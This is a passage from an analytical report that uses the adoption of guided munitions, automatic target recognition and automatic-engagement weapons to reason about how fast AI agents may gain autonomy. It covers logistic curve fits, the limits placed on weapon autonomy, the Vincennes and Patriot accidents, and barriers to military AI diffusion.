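Boulanin and Verbruggen give the main reason, which is that the feasibility of autonomy depends partly on whether developers can map or model the surroundings in advance. An aircraft at altitude meets few obstacles and needs almost nothing beyond a satellite fix to follow a route. A ground vehicle with an exact position fix can still drive into a ditch, because it also has to assess rocks, dust and soft sand as it meets them, usually from incomplete or ambiguous sensor data. Stanford University's vehicle won the second race, in October 2005, with software that handled this uncertainty statistically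 instead of relying on fixed rules. Four vehicles finished the 132-mile course within the ten-hour limit, and a fifth took 13 hours.

That is an impressive improvement in 19 months, but the course had no enemies or ordinary traffic. The difficulty of automated navigation depends heavily on where the machine has to go, so a forecaster who applied the date for aircraft to ground vehicles would have been wrong by more than a decade.

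### The share of guided weapons in air campaigns

Writers most often cite figures showing that guided weapons made up about 8% of the weapons used in the 1991 Gulf War and 68% of those used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. GAO reports the same shares.

Other estimates for 1991 are similar. Air Force Magazine (2000) puts guided weapons at 9% of munitions and laser-guided bombs alone at 4.3%. *Precision Terminal Guidance for Munitions* (1997), from the NATO research advisory group AGARD, reports 7%, but by weight, of the about 90,000 tonnes that US aircraft delivered. Shares by weight and by number can differ a lot if guided bombs are heavier or lighter than the average bomb, so the 7% doesn't belong in the same series as the other figures.

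Air Force Magazine (2003) reports 19,948 guided and 9,251 unguided munitions for 2003, so 68.3% of the 29,199 were guided. The Project on Defense Alternatives (2003), a research group, also gives 68%. It gives the total as 29,900, probably by mistake, since its guided and unguided counts add up to 29,199.

The figures between those dates are less certain. Aviation Week's *Precision* reports that 35% of the roughly 23,000 bombs that US and NATO forces dropped on Yugoslavia in 1999 were guided. It puts the guided share at about 60% for Afghanistan, where the United States had dropped about 8,000 bombs and the campaign was still under way.

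NATO's 1995 bombing of Bosnian Serb forces does not fit the series. Nearly all the munitions were guided, according to Air Force Magazine, but four years later the share was back down to 35%. The share probably depends on what commanders were attacking and how many bombs they needed, as well as what they owned. It can vary just as much within a war. On 21 March 2003, the opening night of the main air campaign against Iraq, coalition aircraft used only guided munitions, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003), yet the share for the whole campaign was 68%.

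### Fitting the curve

The logistic formula from the first section can turn these shares into a speed. Rearranging it gives

ln(A / (K − A)) = r(t − t0)

where A is the share in year t, K the ceiling, r the rate and t0 the midpoint. The left-hand side rises in a straight line over time, so two observations are enough to find the slope, provided that the forecaster assumes a value for K. Suppose first that K is 100%, meaning that every munition would eventually be guided.

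- For 1991, ln(0.08 / 0.92) = −2.442.
- For 2003, ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.754.
- The difference is 3.196 over 12 years, so r = 0.266 a year.
- The 10-to-90 time is 4.394 / 0.266, or 16.5 years.
- The midpoint is 2003 − 0.754 / 0.266, which falls early in 2000.

On this curve, guided weapons passed 10% late in 1991 and would have reached 90% in 2008. A two-parameter curve always fits two data points exactly, so only the campaigns between them can test it.

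| Campaign | Reported share | Share on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | 8% | 8% (used in the fit) |
| Bosnia, 1995 | Nearly all | 20% |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | 35% | 42% |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | About 60% | 56% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 68% | 68% (used in the fit) |

The curve fits 1999 and 2001 fairly well but misses Bosnia by a wide margin. Excluding Bosnia means judging that the campaign was too unusual to count. A forecaster who makes that judgement after seeing the curve is choosing data to suit the answer, so the 16.5-year figure is less certain than the neat table makes it look.

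The result also moves with the end points and the ceiling:

| Data and assumption | Rate r | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|
| 8% in 1991, 68% in 2003, ceiling 100% | 0.27 | 16.5 years |
| 9% in 1991 instead of 8% | 0.26 | 17.2 years |
| 1991 and 1999 only | 0.23 | 19.3 years |
| 1999 and 2003 only | 0.34 | 12.8 years |
| Best fit to 1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003 | 0.27 | 16.3 years |
| 1991 and 2003, ceiling 90% | 0.29 | 15.3 years |
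| 1991 and 2003, ceiling 80% | 0.33 | 13.4 years |
| 1991 and 2003, ceiling 70% | 0.46 | 9.5 years |

Assuming a lower ceiling makes adoption look faster, because 68% is then closer to the ceiling. A ceiling as low as 70% looks unlikely, because the curve would then put the 1999 share at 59%, far above the reported 35%. The series isn't enough to tell an 80% ceiling from a 100% ceiling with any confidence. Most plausible ceilings give an adoption time of about 13 to 19 years.

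GAO's series ends in 2003, so it lacks the later campaigns that should show where the share of guided munitions levels off. Hoehn (2021), in *Precision-Guided Munitions*, a briefing for Congress, says the US military has become reliant on these weapons, which suggests a high share but doesn't give a figure. The curve with a 100% ceiling would pass 98% by 2016. By then JDAMs were among the preferred munitions against the Islamic State group, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but that doesn't show what share of all munitions used were guided.

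#### The five decades before the curve

The 10-to-90 time of 16.5 years leaves out everything before 10%. Guided weapons reached 10% of what American aircraft dropped nearly 49 years after the first homing torpedo. If the curve held, they reached 90% about 65 years after the torpedo, so the 10-to-90 time covers only the last quarter of that period.

Extending the fitted curve backwards does not reliably fill in the missing early years. For 1972 it gives about one guided munition in 1,800, while Watts's upper limit for laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia is one ton in 300, which could be six times as much. Placing his limit at 1972 and joining it to AGARD's 7% for 1991, which is also a share by weight, gives an r of about 0.16 and a 10-to-90 time of about 27 years. These numbers are rough, because Watts's figure is a ceiling averaged over the whole war and leaves out other kinds of guided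 bomb, but they suggest that adoption sped up after 1991. Extending the earlier trend would have given a forecast of about 35% for 2003, roughly half the actual figure.

A logistic curve with one constant rate fits the years after the institution decided to adopt the technology, but it cannot also describe the wait beforehand, which varied from months for submariners to decades for bomber pilots. For anyone forecasting AI agents, that wait is probably harder to estimate than the rate.

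### What went on underneath the curve

In 1991 American precision bombing mostly used laser guidance, in which a bomb homes on a spot of light that a person keeps on the target. By 2003 it also used satellite guidance, in which a bomb flies to coordinates and the crew can turn to the next target at once. GAO reports that between the Yugoslav and Afghan campaigns, use of satellite-guided bombs rose by about 45% and use of laser-guided bombs fell by about 32%. Between Afghanistan and Iraq the trend partly reversed, with satellite guidance down by about 13% and laser guidance up by about 10%.

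Pentagon officials told GAO that they needed both laser-guided and satellite-guided bombs. Laser-guided bombs were more precise and could hit moving targets, but cloud and rain could defeat them. The smooth climb from 8% to 68% therefore combines the later part of laser guidance's spread with the rapid start of satellite guidance. Without satellite guidance, laser guidance might have levelled off at a much lower share.

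Price also helped guided bombs spread. GAO lists unit costs of $14,600 to $23,000 for common laser-guided bombs and $21,100 to $28,400 for a common satellite-guided one, against roughly $2,000 to $8,700 for unguided bombs. A guided bomb cost several times as much, but a commander who needed one or two instead of dozens of unguided bombs could use fewer aircraft and less fuel, and expose crews to less risk.

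The curve also mostly describes one very rich country. In the 2003 Iraq campaign, American aircraft flew 38,089 of 41,404 sorties (92%), according to Government Executive's *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003). British aircraft flew 6%. The US Air Force compiled the munitions count with data from Britain, Australia and Canada, but these allies can hardly have changed it much. The count also leaves out ground forces, so it doesn't show the spread of the laser-guided artillery shell that the US Army put into service in 1982.

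Most other states followed much more slowly. Two decades after the Gulf War, only the United States could use precision strike in distant theatres around the world, according to CSBA's *The Globalization of Precision Strike*. Many observers in the early 1990s had presumed it would proliferate rapidly, Watts writes in CSBA's *Precision Strike*. In The National Interest's *Precision Strike*, he notes that France and Britain had the technical capacity but had not spent the money, and that linking weapons, sensors and communications was very hard. Horowitz and Schwartz also found slow proliferation. In their data, states whose rivals had moderate precision-strike capabilities had more than twice the capability of states whose rivals had very little or a great deal.

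Watts, and Horowitz and Schwartz, were measuring a whole system of satellites, aircraft and munitions, so their findings do not mean that few states owned guided weapons. Heat-seeking missiles are far easier to buy and use, as are the guidance modules that Ukrainian forces now fit to cheap drones. The 16.5 years describe how fast one air force expanded its use of a technology it already had, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for a country starting from nothing.

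Even inside that air force, the ability to use guided weapons spread faster than their use. GAO cites an estimate that about 20% of US aircraft could put a laser-guided bomb on a target in 1991, while nearly every combat aircraft could use some kind of guided weapon by 2003. If "nearly every" means 95% to 99%, the share of aircraft with this ability took roughly 9 to 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with 16.5 years for use. The comparison is loose because the 1991 estimate covers only laser guidance. But a survey of aircraft in 2003 would have shown almost complete adoption when a third of the bombs were still unguided.

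The spread of guided weapons is a limited basis for forecasting AI agents' autonomy, mainly because guidance took over the steering only after a person had decided what to hit. The approval process did not shrink as the share of guided weapons rose. GAO describes target information passing through command centres, where analysts assessed it and commanders gave final approval before a strike. To limit harm to civilians, US forces sometimes sent target choices up to senior leaders. In Afghanistan, aircrews often took coordinates by voice radio, wrote them on a kneeboard, read them back, and typed them into the weapon with as many as 51 keystrokes.

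People also began to choose targets later. Watts reports that 20% of sorties in the 1991 campaign received or changed their targets after take-off, while in 2003 more than 90% received updated target information in flight. The closest equivalent among AI agents is software that makes a payment once a clerk has approved the amount and the recipient. The record from 1991 to 2003 shows how quickly one organisation came to rely on machines to carry out decisions that people had made. Over the same years, people still chose the target for almost every bomb.

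## How fast did automatic target recognition and automatic engagement spread?

Guided bombs steer themselves to targets that people have already chosen. Two other functions help choose the targets. Automatic target recognition software detects and classifies targets by comparing sensor data with stored or learned patterns. In automatic engagement, a system selects targets and fires at them without a person approving each shot. Dozens of states own weapons that can do one or both, but for decades armed forces let these weapons fire on their own in only a few situations. This makes them the closest military parallel to an AI agent that can make a payment but has to ask for approval first.

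### Target recognition since the 1970s

Engineers developed the first target recognition software in the 1970s, and the way it works changed very little over the next four decades. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 study for SIPRI, developers store the signatures of certain target types in a library, and the software checks sensor readings against them. It typically recognises a tank by its shape and height, a submarine by its sound, and a missile by its speed or radio emissions. It ignores anything that doesn't match and cannot learn new target types once the weapon is in use.

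This works for large, distinctive objects in good weather against a plain background. In clutter or bad weather, false detections increase sharply. Rocks, wrecks and buildings resemble parts of a target, and rain and dust obscure real targets. Developers can require a closer match, but then the software misses more real targets.

Clutter can make most of a system's alarms false, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the software checks 10,000 patches of ground, one of which contains a tank that it always detects. If it wrongly flags one empty patch in 10,000, it raises about one false alarm, and about half its alarms are correct. If clutter raises the error rate to one in 100, it raises about 100 false alarms, and only about 1% of its alarms are correct. An analyst can sort through those alarms, but a weapon that fired at each one would be useless or dangerous.

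Automatic target recognition is much easier at sea and in the air than on land. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention a small surveillance drone, the ScanEagle, whose software can only tell water from everything else. That is enough to find objects on the surface of the sea, but it would be useless on land.

Two problems held back automatic target recognition. Developers needed images of each target in many settings and kinds of weather, and armed forces often classified the images they had. Machine learning could replace hand-written target signatures, but its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs was hard to predict. In 2017 the two researchers found that target recognition still used machine learning only in experiments.

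Deep learning was already changing the field by then. It uses many-layered neural networks that learn from labelled examples which features matter, so engineers no longer have to specify what a tank looks like. In 2012 one such network had an error rate of about 15% in the ImageNet photo-classification contest, against about 26% for the next best entry. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to apply similar methods to drone video, with analysts checking the results. Five years from a civilian breakthrough to a military programme is quick by the standards of the previous section.

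Learned patterns, like stored ones, still seem to depend on conditions resembling those in the data they came from. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in one US Army corps identified tanks correctly about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. Newer models have probably improved on that.

No source gives the share of weapons with target recognition for a series of years, so we cannot fit an adoption curve. The 2017 dataset shows that many systems used target recognition only to advise a person or pass on what they found. The Triton surveillance drone, for example, can zoom in on chosen target types and send the images to its operators.

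### Four kinds of weapon that can fire by themselves

The same dataset is the most complete public record of who owns weapons with automatic engagement. For each kind of weapon, the table shows the earliest dated system in the dataset and the number of states that had that kind by 2017.

| Kind of weapon | Earliest dated system | States | When it fires without approval of each shot |
|---|---|---|---|
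| Air defence | AK-630, a Soviet ship gun, 1976 | At least 89, including semi-automatic systems | Mostly at incoming missiles and rockets, under supervision |
| Vehicle protection | Drozd, Soviet Union, 1978 | 10 | Whenever the crew switches it on |
| Robotic sentry guns | SGR-A1, South Korea, 2006 | 4 | No confirmed case |
| Loitering weapons | Harpy, Israel, by 1994 | At least 6 | Mainly at enemy radars |

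#### Ships and bases

Automatic air defence is older than the table suggests. Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory developed the first such system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. Radar detects an approaching object, and a computer predicts its path and controls the fire. Radars and computers have since improved greatly, but Boulanin and Verbruggen judge that the basic technology has not changed.

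Adoption picked up in the late 1970s, when sea-skimming missiles threatened warships. The AK-630 is listed under 1976, and Phalanx, the US Navy's gun for last-ditch defence, under 1980. Aegis, which links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, entered service with the cruiser USS *Ticonderoga* in 1983. Patriot, a land-based missile system, followed in 1984.

In SIPRI's appendix, the eight air defence types dated between 1976 and 1989 average 15 user states each, while the nine dated 2000 or later average about two. Newer types have had less time to spread, but that explains only part of the gap, since the Russian Pantsir had ten users within five years. Of the 89 states that own any of the types, 63 own more than one.

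The figure of 89 owners is generous because it includes systems such as the S-75, which NATO calls the SA-2 and which a crew on the ground guides. The S-75 dates from 1957 and is the oldest model still in use. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted only supervised automatic defences and named 30 countries, 29 of them UN members, or 15% of the UN's membership. But they write in one place that these countries use such systems and in another that they "employ or have in development" at least one. Depending on the definition, between about a seventh and almost half of all states owned an automatic air defence by the mid-2010s.

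#### Vehicles

Active protection systems, which destroy rockets and missiles aimed at armoured vehicles, act too fast for a crew to approve each shot, though the crew can turn the system on or off. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away.

Owners therefore have to authorize all shots or none, and many authorized none. The Soviet Union introduced the Drozd in 1978. The United States had pioneered the technology but had fielded no such system by 2017, partly because the explosive rounds could harm civilians or friendly soldiers nearby. Israel used its Trophy system in Gaza in 2014 and reported far fewer vehicle losses than in its 2006 war in Lebanon. The US Army bought Trophy for some of its Abrams tanks in 2018, four decades after the Drozd. The timing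 depended more on the risk to bystanders and the growing threat from cheap anti-tank missiles than on whether the technology existed.

#### Sentry guns and loitering weapons

SIPRI found only three models of robotic sentry gun, which monitor borders or bases for intruders. They are the only weapons in its study that use target recognition to detect people. The software recognises people by heat and movement but cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

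South Korea's Super aEgis II, completed in 2010, is the clearest case of customers refusing autonomy that a company had already built. DODAAM designed the gun to find, warn and shoot intruders by itself. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode that requires an operator to enter a password before the gun can fire. DODAAM told the BBC in 2015 that every customer used that mode. The other two models reportedly can only alert an operator, although SIPRI's appendix lists them among the 49 systems with automatic engagement. Scharre and Horowitz also found that sources disagree about whether a South Korean sentry gun can fire without permission.

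Boulanin and Verbruggen identified four operational types of loitering weapon that can find and attack targets unaided, all Israeli. Six states operated the Harpy, and five operated its successor, the Harop. Owners seem to have used the fully automatic mode only against air defence radars. Azerbaijan reportedly kept an operator in control when it used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, against targets that included a bus full of volunteers.

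### Where permission stopped

Scharre and Horowitz describe the limits that states had placed on supervised automatic weapons by 2015. The weapons defended staffed bases and crewed vehicles, and they fired at objects such as missiles, rockets and aircraft, never at people. An operator watched in real time and was close enough to shut the system down by hand if its software failed. Forces used the automatic mode when requiring a person to approve each shot would have made the defence ineffective.

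The same limits appear when armed forces use a single design in different places. The ship-mounted Phalanx can fire at fast boats as well as missiles. Its land version, which protects bases, fires only at incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

Permission also depends on how much freedom a weapon has after launch. The Harpy and the American HARM missile both home on radar signals, but the Harpy can fly for at least 2.7 hours, while the HARM flies for about four and a half minutes. The HARM has no time to search for a target, so a pilot has to fire it at a known radar. The Harpy can search a wide area, and whoever launches it does not know which radar it will hit. Scharre and Horowitz therefore classify the HARM as a homing weapon and the Harpy as an autonomous one, even though a loitering weapon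 like the Harpy does not need a more sophisticated sensor.

Britain's Brimstone missile shows that, even within one armed force, permission to use an automatic function can lag behind the technology. The first version, in service from 2005, could find armoured vehicles in an assigned area using its own radar. The Royal Air Force could not use this function in Afghanistan because the rules of engagement required a person to identify the target. In 2008 it introduced a version that could also be guided by a laser a person held on the target, which reduced the missile's autonomy but made it usable there.

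The delay in permission was therefore not a single number, even for one function:

- For last-second defence of ships, permission came with the weapon, so the delay was close to zero.
- For vehicle protection, the US delay was about 40 years if counted from the first Soviet system.
- For the Harpy's automatic mode outside attacks on air defences, it was at least 23 years, from 1994 to SIPRI's study in 2017.
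- For automatic fire by the Super aEgis II, it was at least five years, from 2010 to 2015.

The last two figures are minimums because permission had not been granted when researchers stopped looking. Statisticians call such observations censored. A forecaster who averaged only the completed delays would leave out many of the longest ones and underestimate how long permission takes.

### Offensive weapons that forces gave up

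Several states developed weapons that would have gone beyond these limits, then dropped them. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship Tomahawk missile that searched for ships by itself, but withdrew it in the 1990s. The United States also cancelled Tacit Rainbow, a loitering anti-radar missile, and LOCAAS, a small loitering anti-tank weapon that had been in development since 1990. Germany cancelled its TARES drone, and Britain cancelled its BLADE project.

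Boulanin and Verbruggen name controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason for the cancellations, along with cost and technical problems. They report that the US Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. But test failures and cost explain at least one of the cancellations. The US Army's NLOS-LS, a missile launcher that was also meant to fire a loitering munition, was cancelled after four of six missiles missed their targets in tests in early 2010, and each missile was very expensive. Counting every cancelled project as a refusal of permission would exaggerate how often the objection was to autonomy itself.

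Encapsulated torpedo mines are an exception in the other direction. They wait on the seabed and release a homing torpedo when they detect a ship, so in effect they choose their own targets. The United States kept such mines for years and then retired them, and Scharre and Horowitz report that Russia and China still had them in 2015. These mines attracted much less debate than drones, perhaps because they stay in one place and there are few civilians at sea.

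### National review and international talks

In November 2012, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which put US limits on autonomous weapons in writing but did not ban them. It exempted supervised defences from its senior-level review only if they did not select people as targets. The directive mostly turned existing practice into a rule.

Later revisions changed less than their publicity suggested. A 2017 update was administrative. The January 2023 version kept the review, set up a working group to help officials with it, and added a requirement to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. It also extended the exemption to supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The president ordered a rewrite in June 2026, which shows that such a limit can come up for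 change quickly.

No international rule sets a limit specific to autonomous weapons. States have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members, as Le Poidevin (2026) reports for Reuters. An expert group finished three years of work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted a final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The convention's review conference in November then had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty.

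The UN arms conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block a mandate. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference instead asked experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but did not decide whether it will be binding. The earliest result would come about 14 years after the talks began.

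Support for binding rules is nevertheless broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, though Jurist describes the 98 as states that support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. In 2017 the campaign counted 19 states in favour of a ban, which is a different position, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure growth. In practice each state still decides for itself how far its weapons may act without approval.

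### Two accidents and their aftermath

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system did not fire by itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen recount that it correctly showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian signal. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, believed a combat aircraft was descending towards them.

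The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reached a similar conclusion within weeks. It found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and expectation had led the crew to misread its data. Fogarty recommended clearer displays, including a better indication of altitude changes. The Navy later paid for a long research programme on decisions under stress. The ship already had a human approval step, so the accident gave no reason to add one.

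On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a missile that attacks radars. The system's criteria for such missiles were broad and not tailored to the threat in Iraq. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, lacked their full communications equipment, and had not trained to spot false alarms. The jet's identification signal had probably failed as well.

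On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after reporting a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, and the system fired.

After reviewing Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Errors were likely because there were far more aircraft flights than missiles. According to the report, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 4,600, it would have produced as many false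 missiles as real ones.

The Army revised Patriot's software and procedures, but John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the follow-up, argued in 2017 that crews' training still relied too heavily on routine drills to prepare them to supervise the system well. Patriot kept its automatic mode. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* describes both a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode. Buyers do not seem to have been deterred, since 14 states were using Patriot by 2017.

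These two accidents led mainly to new displays, software and training rather than to less autonomy. They are also conflicting evidence on whether human approval improves safety, because the *Vincennes* crew overrode correct data, while the crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification. SIPRI warns that a person who relies too heavily on a machine's recommendations can become a "passive approver", and in that case an approval step adds little safety.

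### Why the ceiling matters more than the slope

Guided bombs and automatic engagement both spread widely, but their use levelled off at very different points. The curve fitted to guided weapons in the previous section, with a ceiling of 100%, gives a share of 98% for 2014. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a report that 96% of US strikes in Syria that year used precision-guided weapons, although the report appeared when the campaign had only just begun. They also cite 100% for NATO's strikes on Libya in 2011, where the curve gives 95%. Machines therefore seem to have taken over almost all steering. They had not taken over choosing targets and firing without approval to the same extent, although the technology had worked for decades and had dozens of owners.

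The logistic formula shows how much this matters to a forecast. Suppose that 1% of some task is now automatic, and that this share grows towards a ceiling of 50% at a rate r of 0.27 a year, about the rate for guided bombs. The starting share and ceiling are invented.

| Assumption | Share after 5 years | Share after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.27, ceiling 50% | 3.6% | 50% |
| Rate halved | 1.9% | 41% |
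| Ceiling halved | 3.5% | 25% |

Over five years the growth rate matters most, and halving the ceiling makes almost no difference, but over 40 years the ceiling matters most and the rate matters little. A forecast based only on the early growth of automatic weapons, or of AI agents, could therefore be right for several years and still end up wrong by a factor of two or more.

The ceiling also seems to depend more on which uses people allow than on the spread of the machines. One way to write it is

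K = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each w is the share of all engagements that belong to one kind of use, and p is the fraction of those in which the machine eventually fires without approval. Take an invented navy in which last-second missile defence makes up 5% of engagements, and the machine fires unaided in 80% of them. If it needs approval for everything else, K is 4%. Equipping more ships cannot raise the share above that. If the navy then allows automatic attacks on radars, which make up another 10% of its engagements, and uses the mode 80% of the time, K rises to 12%. One decision triples the ceiling, and nothing in the earlier growth would have predicted it.

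The evidence that unapproved use levelled off is weaker than the evidence on ownership, because it rests on doctrine, manufacturers' statements and a few known episodes. It may also be going out of date. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as already a reality and "spreading fast". The paper argues for a treaty and gives no count to support that phrase, but reports in 2026 of drones attacking without help also suggest that such weapons are spreading. If these accounts are right, the plateau from the late 1970s to the mid-2010s came between two rises, and a logistic curve with one fixed ceiling would miss the second.

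## What made militaries adopt autonomy quickly or slowly?

Navies let ship guns fire by themselves as soon as the guns entered service, but the US Army bought its first vehicle protection system 40 years after the Soviet Union introduced one. Both technologies existed by 1980, so technical ability explains little of the difference. Researchers who study military innovation look instead at money, organisation and the pressure of war. A forecaster needs to know which of these mattered most, because only some of them will affect how fast AI agents gain autonomy.

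### Money and organisation

Michael Horowitz, who found with Schwartz that precision strike had spread slowly between states, proposed a more general theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). Under his adoption-capacity theory, how fast an armed force adopts an innovation depends on its cost and on how much the force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require extensive reorganisation, and few navies have ever operated them on a large scale. Suicide bombing costs very little, but some long-established armed groups never adopted it because it did not suit their organisation.

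The theory fits the history of guided bombs. By 1972 the US Air Force had effective, affordable laser-guided bombs, but relying on them would have devalued the dive-bombing skill that gave its pilots their standing. An automatic gun on a warship required much less change, because it did a job that no sailor could do fast enough and left most other jobs as they were.

The theory is hard to use for forecasting because the amount of reorganisation is easiest to see afterwards. An analyst in 1972 could have looked up the price of a bomb, but would have struggled to quantify the culture of fighter squadrons. A forecaster would have to choose a measure of organisational change before knowing the outcome.

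The political scientist Jeffrey Ding warns against the "innovation fallacy" of judging a country's technological strength by what it invents instead of how widely it uses inventions. In his main historical example, Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead economically by spreading machine tools, and the skills to use them, across its industries. Ding's argument is about who gains from a technology and doesn't estimate how fast it spreads, but it suggests measuring how many ordinary users have the technology and know how to work with it.

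### Eight barriers in the US armed forces

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) builds on both ideas. Jake Steckler is a former Army aviation officer now at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. He sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, using autonomous drones as his main example, and then asks which would remain in a total war against an equally strong opponent.

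| Barrier | One of his examples | What he expects in a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Object-recognition models small enough for a drone do about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as accessories to helicopters | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed the purchase of one small attack drone | Speeds up |
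| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and rare earth minerals | Output grows, but the shortages of parts last for years |
| Testing | The Fire Scout helicopter drone needed six years of assessments | Shortens, down to some minimum of safety |
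| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis postponed an AI software update that he did not trust | Stays complex, whatever the urgency |
| Oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Loosens, but commanders still approve the use of force |

Oversight is the barrier most similar to the delay in permission, and Steckler expects it to outlast most of the others. He thinks only a war much larger and faster than any so far, fought mainly by machines, might change that.

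Steckler draws on his own service, published reports, and interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. His footnotes cite about seven interviewees, including Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's AI centre. The study explains well how delays come about, but it is less useful for estimating them, because Steckler picked cases to illustrate his barriers and did not count how many programmes met each barrier or how many years they lost to it. Cases chosen this way will include more failures than a random sample would.

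The dates of his main cases still show how widely the speeds vary. The last column is calculated from them.

| Programme | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD missile defence system | Contract in 1992 | Fielded in 2008 | 16 years |
| Fire Scout helicopter drone | Contract in 2012 | Cleared for operations in 2019 | 7 years |
| Apache helicopters paired with Shadow drones | 2014 | Army ended it in 2025 | 11 years, then abandoned |
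| Replicator, a plan for cheap autonomous drones | 2023 | Hundreds delivered by August 2025, against a goal of several thousand | Missed its 24-month deadline |
| LUCAS attack drone | Contract in summer 2025 | Used in combat | Under 1 year |

The Fire Scout program started quickly, but the first flight would have been a very poor guide to the date of adoption. The Navy received an urgent request from the field in 2011 and signed a $262 million contract in 2012. The aircraft first flew a year later, but development and safety assessments then took until 2019. After accidents in 2020, the Navy grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 it decided to give up the aircraft.

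Replicator's problems were mostly administrative. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that the team had to use the services' existing contracts because the money came from the services' budgets. A committee from those services chose the drones, and most of what arrived was the Switchblade, which costs about $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. The Pentagon also issued no new doctrine, so units received the drones without guidance on how to use them.

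The US Army kept trying to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones for about a decade from 2014, partly because officers who reported success got promoted and those who saw the problems had no good way to report them. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force had flown helicopters and drones together, and its commander says that mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army then tried to make such pairing routine, but the Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. Steckler served in one of the squadrons, which the Army named its best aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

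Counting the units equipped with Shadows would have made this look like successful adoption for most of those years. The case also shows that institutions that are slow to adopt a technology can be slow to abandon it, so an adoption curve may stay high after users have lost interest.

LUCAS, the exception that was adopted quickly, came from a company that may have had as few as 15 employees and won a contract worth $30 million. Its engineers copied the design from the Iranian Shahed drone. Steckler rightly presents it as a success in producing cheap weapons quickly. But the Army, Navy and Air Force did not have to trust a machine with a new kind of judgement, so LUCAS is little evidence of how fast they would permit one.

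### Ukraine, the fast case

Ukraine has had a much stronger reason to hurry. Its armed forces took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and now they can do it in two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that soldiers do not worry about fielding something that fails, since they can stop using it. They can do this because the drones are cheap and plentiful.

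Guidance over the last part of a drone's flight has spread furthest. An operator picks a target on a video screen, and the drone keeps heading for it even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for about $300 per drone. CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, who have a stake in the technology, not from a controlled trial. Ukrainian forces expect the drones to hit within a reasonable radius rather than on a particular point.

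Even so, the savings are large. Suppose that a drone costs $500, that 15% get through without the module and 75% with it. Each arrival then costs $500 / 0.15, or about $3,300, without the module, and $800 / 0.75, or about $1,070, with it. More generally, if the drone costs P dollars, the module pays for itself when

(P + 300) / 0.75 < P / 0.15,

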